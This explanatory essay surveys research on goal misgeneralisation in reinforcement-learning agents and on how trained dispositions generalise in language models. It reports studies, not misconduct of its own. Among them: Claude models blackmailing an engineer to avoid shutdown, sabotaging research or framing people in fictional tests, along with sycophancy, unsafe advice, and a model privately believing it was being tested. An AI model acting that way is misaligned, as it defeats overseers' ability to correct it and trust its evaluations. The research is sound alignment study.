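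Placing the coin at random in 2 per cent of the training levels made the agents much more likely to go for it in the test levels, and placing it at random more often helped further. The 2 per cent change had this effect even though an agent that always went right would have lost very little reward. Such an agent would still have reached the coin in at least 98 per cent of the training levels it completed.

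A little variety helped less in another game, where a mouse looks for cheese in a maze. When the cheese was always in the top right corner during training, the mouse learned to go to that corner. The researchers then varied the cheese's position within a region around the corner. As they enlarged the region, the mouse got better at finding cheese elsewhere, but it kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large. This is probably because a mouse heading for the corner would still end up near the cheese, so these mazes separated the two goals less than levels with a coin in the middle did.

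In a second version of the maze, the agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line. The researchers then offered it a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It went for the gem in 89 per cent of 102 trials (leaving out those where it had to cross the line to reach the gem). Whether this was a mistake depends on whether the designers wanted it to find lines or yellow things, and the training had not required them to decide. The designers' own goal can be as unsettled as the goal of Hare's learner driver before the emergency.

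An agent can also learn to pursue something that was only a means to the reward. In a game with keys and chests, the agent earned rewards by opening chests, and each chest used up one key. Training had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. In tests with twice as many keys as chests, the agent routinely collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, even though half the keys were useless.

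In all these games, the training data did not determine which goal the agent would learn. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn a substitute goal when it is easier to learn than the intended one, perhaps because it involves simpler features or because progress towards it is more frequent. These tendencies, called inductive biases, play the same role as a human learner's prior expectations about rules. An observer who knew an agent's biases well could predict which goal it would learn, but the biases are hard to work out in advance.

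### Defining goal misgeneralisation

An agent that does badly in a new situation may be pursuing the wrong goal or may be unable to cope. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) distinguish these cases in *Goal Misgeneralization*. They call a model capable of a task in some setting if people could quickly tune it to do the task well there. Its behaviour is consistent with a goal if it does the corresponding task well without any tuning. Goal misgeneralisation occurs if, in a new setting, the model is capable of achieving the intended goal, but its behaviour is not consistent with that goal and is consistent with another.

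In one of their examples, an agent must visit coloured spheres in the right order. During training, a bot that knew the order went round with the agent, and the agent learned to follow it. The researchers then replaced the bot with one that visited the spheres in a wrong order. The agent followed it anyway and was penalised repeatedly, even though it could observe its own past rewards. This counts as goal misgeneralisation because the agent moved around skilfully while pursuing the wrong goal. When the researchers instead turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map, which was a failure of capability.

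The definition does not require the model to represent a goal internally or to want anything. Shah and colleagues also point out that several goals may be consistent with the same behaviour. The definition therefore identifies candidate goals, but not which one governs the agent. This is enough to show that something has gone wrong, because an agent that skilfully follows a misleading bot can't be trying to visit the spheres in the right order. It is less useful for predicting what the agent will do next.

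An agent can learn a substitute goal even if it doesn't coincide perfectly with the intended one during training. In another of their games, an agent gains a point for each apple it collects and loses one whenever a monster catches it. It can also collect shields, which give no points but protect it from monsters. The researchers trained an agent on 25-step games and tested it on 200-step games. Monsters were nearly always present for the first 25 steps, so shields were usually worth having. In the longer games, the agent often destroyed all the monsters but kept collecting shields when it should have been collecting apples. It had the information it needed to learn the difference, because during training it had received points for apples and never for shields.

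This agent collected more shields and fewer apples than one trained on the long games, but it did not ignore apples. Its behaviour fell between "always prefer shields" and "prefer shields when there are monsters". An observer who had considered only those two goals would have been wrong whichever one they chose.

A language model can learn an unintended rule from a few examples, without any reinforcement learning. Shah and colleagues showed Gopher ten examples in which someone asked for the values of the letters in an expression like *x* + *y* − 3 and then evaluated it. Every example had exactly two unknown letters. Gopher correctly handled expressions with one or three unknowns, but when given 6 + 2, it replied, "What's 6?" The examples fitted both "ask for whatever you don't know" and "ask at least one question before you answer".

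### When an observer can rule out an action

In these experiments, the main uncertainty was about the agent's goal. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) prove in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* that even an observer who knows the agent's goal may be unable to predict its actions. This is because the observer may not know what the agent believes about new situations.

They describe an agent's beliefs as a world model, a set of causes and effects that the agent uses to work out what each action would lead to. They claim only that a world model can represent how an AI system makes decisions, not that the system literally contains one. The agent chooses whichever action has the highest expected utility according to its world model. The observer can see the agent's circumstances, its decisions and the resulting utility, but not the world model.

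Their central assumption is that the agent is grounded in its training environment, which means that its beliefs about the effects of each decision match the real effects there. If *V* stands for all the variables in the model, *P̂* for the agent's probabilities and *P* for the true ones, then for every decision *d*,

*P̂*_d(*V*) = *P*_d(*V*).

This is reasonable for an agent that has made each decision many times and seen the results. But an agent can know exactly how often a treatment works without knowing why, and the reasons matter when circumstances change.

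Their example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, A and B, for a disease that blood pressure also affects. The AI knows the exact recovery rate for each treatment among patients with good blood pressure and among those with poor blood pressure. Doctors now want to use it for patients who also take a second drug, which gives them all good blood pressure. The AI's goal is still for as many patients as possible to recover, and the observer wants to know which treatment it will choose.

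The table translates their equations into five equally common kinds of patient, whom the observer can't tell apart. Each entry shows whether that kind of patient recovers.

| Kind of patient | Natural blood pressure | A alone | B alone | A with second drug, model 1 | B with second drug, model 1 | A with second drug, model 2 | B with second drug, model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | good | no | yes | no | yes | no | yes |
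| 2 | poor | no | yes | no | no | yes | no |
| 3 | poor | yes | no | no | yes | yes | no |
| 4 | good | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 5 | poor | no | no | no | yes | yes | no |
| Share who recover | | 40% | 60% | 20% | 80% | 80% | 40% |

The two world models match on everything that happened in training and differ only on patients with poor blood pressure who take the second drug. An AI with model 1 would choose treatment B for the new patients, while an AI with model 2 would choose treatment A.

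An observer can't be sure that the AI will choose B, even though B worked better overall in training and cured everyone with naturally good blood pressure, while A cured only half of them. People who need a drug to get good blood pressure may differ in other ways from people who have it naturally, so the AI might believe that A is better for those who need the drug.

To rule out treatment A, the observer has to show that B would be better even on the assumptions most favourable to A. Let *q* be the share of patients with naturally good blood pressure, and let *a* and *b* be their recovery rates on the two treatments. The second drug changes nothing for these patients. For the rest, the observer must allow for the possibility that A cures all of them and B cures none. If the treatments themselves don't affect blood pressure and the AI knows nothing else about the patient, the theorem reduces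 to a simple condition. The observer can be certain that the AI will not choose A if

*qb* > *qa* + (1 − *q*).

If the condition fails, some world model that fits all the observations makes A at least as good as B.

In the example, *q* is 0.4, *a* is 0.5 and *b* is 1. The left side is 0.4 and the right side is 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8, so the observer can't rule out A. With the same recovery rates, they could rule it out if more than two thirds of the training patients had naturally good blood pressure. If half of the patients or fewer had it, no recovery rates would let the observer rule out A. So what an observer can rule out depends heavily on how often the new condition occurred naturally during training.

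Bellot and colleagues call an agent weakly predictable in a new situation if an observer can rule out at least one action, and strongly predictable if the observer can rule out all but one. Weak predictability is sometimes enough, because the observer may be able to rule out the dangerous action.

These are worst-case results. Model 2 implies that treatment A would cure every patient whose blood pressure had been poor and that B would cure none of them, which a doctor might reasonably think very unlikely. The doctor could still make a confident prediction, but the confidence would come from medical knowledge and not from the AI's behaviour. The results are optimistic in another respect, because they assume that the observer knows the agent's goal and that the agent always chooses what it believes is best. Neither assumption is certain to hold for an agent like the one in the coin experiment.

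### How far trained conduct spreads in language models

Companies train language models on a limited range of conversations, and people then use them for a much wider range. Good behaviour in the training conversations is consistent with a broad disposition to behave well, but also with many narrower ones. Researchers can test how broad the disposition is by training a model on one kind of case and measuring its behaviour in others.

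Anthropic did this after finding that its Claude 4 models sometimes behaved very badly in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried several ways of training the behaviour out of Claude Sonnet 4. In the tests, the model could blackmail somebody, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. The table measures training data in tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model processes.

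| Extra training | Amount of data | Misbehaviour in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| none | none | 22% |
| refusing to misbehave in similar dilemmas | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| refusing, with more reasoning about ethics | about 30 million tokens | 3% |
| the same, with more examples | 85 million tokens | 1% |
| advising users about their own ethical dilemmas | 3 million tokens | 1% |

Training the model on thousands of examples of the right action, in dilemmas much like the tests, had surprisingly little effect on how it behaved in those tests. Examples that also gave good reasons for the action worked far better. But training on such dilemmas did not reduce misbehaviour in a broader set of automated audits, which suggests the model had learned a narrow disposition, something like "behave well in dilemmas of this kind".

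The results with the advice data suggest that the model learned a broader disposition. In those conversations a user faced the dilemma and the model only gave advice, so the examples looked very different from the tests. Yet the model did as well in the tests as one trained on 28 times as much data about similar dilemmas, and it misbehaved least in the audits. The change of format alone can't explain this. Before training, Anthropic had Claude rewrite each piece of advice to fit the company's constitution, a document about how Claude should behave and why. Without that step, the rate of misbehaviour was 19 per cent, hardly better than with no extra training.

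Training on other kinds of material also changed behaviour in situations unlike the training examples. Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on documents about the constitution and on stories about AI systems behaving well. The stories did not focus on blackmail, but the rate of blackmail fell from 65 to 19 per cent. One explanation for these results is that giving a model reasons rules out narrow rules that would fit the actions alone. Refusing to blackmail an engineer is consistent with the rule "never blackmail engineers", but an explanation of why blackmail is wrong also applies to sabotage. The researchers say they don't fully understand why their methods work, and their tests cover only some of the situations a model may face.

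Claude Sonnet 4 also misbehaved more often when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude, which few observers would have predicted. It had apparently learned from its earlier training, in part, how Claude behaves, and it applied this less when playing a different AI.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents devise training methods to reduce ten common faults in models, including deception and sycophancy (excessive agreement or flattery). The best methods also improved behaviour on a benchmark the agents had not used and in audits with longer conversations. This suggests that the trained models' dispositions were broader than the tests the agents were trying to pass. The methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger, but this is evidence that the training is useful for other models, not that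 any one model's disposition is broad.

Bad behaviour also spreads across subjects, sometimes by a predictable amount. In *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026) trained five language models to behave badly on one subject and measured how they behaved on others. Some learned to give unsafe advice about medicine or extreme sports and were then asked about subjects such as cooking and do-it-yourself repairs. Others learned to be sycophantic about legal or medical questions.

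For each pair of subjects, the rates of bad behaviour followed roughly the same formula, whichever model the researchers used and however long they trained it:

Φ⁻¹(rate in the new subject) ≈ α + β × Φ⁻¹(rate in the trained subject)

The function Φ⁻¹ converts a percentage into standard deviations on a bell curve, so that 50 per cent becomes 0, 84 per cent becomes 1 and 98 per cent becomes 2. The slope β measures how strongly an increase in one subject carries over to the other. For sycophancy, the two rates were almost equal, which suggests a very broad disposition. Unsafe advice also spread to every subject tested, but usually less completely.

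The slope for unsafe advice depended on which of the language model's successive layers the training changed. The slope from medical advice to do-it-yourself advice was 0.63 when training changed only the first three layers and 0.37 when it changed only the last three. The following table shows what this difference could mean, using an invented value of −1 for α in both cases.

| Unsafe medical answers | Unsafe do-it-yourself answers, slope 0.63 | Unsafe do-it-yourself answers, slope 0.37 |
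|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16% | 16% |
| 84% | 36% | 26% |
| 98% | 60% | 40% |

Two models can therefore learn from the same examples and give unsafe medical answers equally often, yet differ in how broad their dispositions are. An observer who saw only the training examples and the medical answers could not tell the models apart. Common ways of restraining training, such as limiting the size of the changes, made little difference to the slope. They reduced unsafe advice in other subjects mainly by making the model learn less of it.

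The formula is useful only to someone who has already measured both subjects in other models, because α and β come from those measurements. When Mukherjee and colleagues predicted a model's results from those of the other four, the predictions typically explained 94 per cent of the variation in sycophancy but only 67 per cent of the variation in unsafe advice. How most agents generalise is good evidence about a new one, but the new one may be an exception. OLMo, for example, had a slope of just 0.16 from extreme sports to medicine, while the other models had slopes between 0.39 and 0.66.

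In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026), writing about the priorities of an Anthropic research team, says that alignment training often generalises poorly and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts, which points to narrow dispositions. This is a general judgement, not an experimental result, but it is consistent with the failure of direct training on dilemmas and suggests that the broader effects of the advice data are not yet typical.

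Together, these results give an observer no general reason to assume that trained behaviour generalises either narrowly or broadly. Sycophancy about legal questions is good evidence of sycophancy about money, but refusing to blackmail somebody in a test is weak evidence of good behaviour elsewhere.

### Evidence from inside the agent

An observer can study more than behaviour when the agent is an AI system. As a language model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers called activations, which researchers can record and try to interpret. Lindsey gives two reasons why interpreting them has become more urgent. The latest models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so researchers learn less from reading their output, and investigations of bad behaviour often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted.

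Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) combined the two kinds of evidence in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. They had the language model GPT-OSS-20B navigate text mazes to a goal square. The model could see the whole maze and chose one step at a time. It chose the best step less often in larger mazes and in mazes with more walls. Rotating or reflecting a maze made no significant difference.

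Behaviour alone does not show whether a wrong step came from a different goal or from a mistake, as with Ben and his tins of anchovies. In some mazes, the model needed a key to open a door on the way to the goal, and it got the key and reached the goal every time. When the door was removed, the key was useless, but the model still picked it up in 17 per cent of its attempts. Only about 3 per cent of its steps in these mazes were wrong, but 75 per cent of those were towards the key, so the key does seem to have attracted it. The model may have treated getting the key as a goal in itself, or it may have mistakenly believed that a key in a maze must be useful for something.

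Arghal and colleagues used probes, small programs trained to predict some fact from the model's activations. The probes recovered a rough map of the maze, including the approximate positions of the model and the goal. They also recovered some of the steps the model planned to take. The model's actions were broadly consistent with this internal map. Before the model reasoned about its next move, the activations held more information about the layout and later steps, and afterwards they held more about the immediate move.

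This helps to separate beliefs from goals. Suppose the model turns left when the goal is on the right. If its internal map also has the goal on the right, the observer has some reason to think the model made a planning error or was pursuing something else. If the map has the goal on the left, turning left was a sensible way to reach the goal, given the model's mistaken belief about where it was.

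But a probe shows only that the activations contain some information, not that the model uses it to choose its actions. The researchers had also told the model where the goal was, so it could represent that square without aiming to reach it. To show that the representation guides the model's actions, an observer would have to change the representation and see whether the model heads somewhere else.

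Researchers also have to work out what a representation encodes. Suppose they had trained a probe to find the coin's position using only the original levels, where the coin was always at the right-hand end. A probe that had found the end of the level instead would have given the right answer every time, and the researchers could have wrongly concluded that the agent was tracking coins. They would have needed levels with the coin somewhere else to find the mistake, just as they needed such levels to find out what the agent was pursuing.

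*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) presents another method, which trains one model to describe activations in words and a second to reconstruct the activations from the description. Applied to Claude Opus 4.6, the method revealed cases in which the model's activations encoded a belief that it was being tested, but its output did not mention this.

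Good test results are hard to interpret when a model thinks it is being tested, because "behave well" and "behave well when this looks like a test" then call for the same conduct. Similarly, a child who shares her toys while her parents watch might not share them when they are away. Evidence that a model suspected a test doesn't prove that it follows the second rule, since it might have behaved just as well without the suspicion, but it does mean that the test could not distinguish between the two rules.

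The descriptions also need checking, because training rewards them for letting the second model reconstruct the activations, not directly for being true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore confirmed their findings with other methods, including changing the prompt and seeing how the model's behaviour changed.
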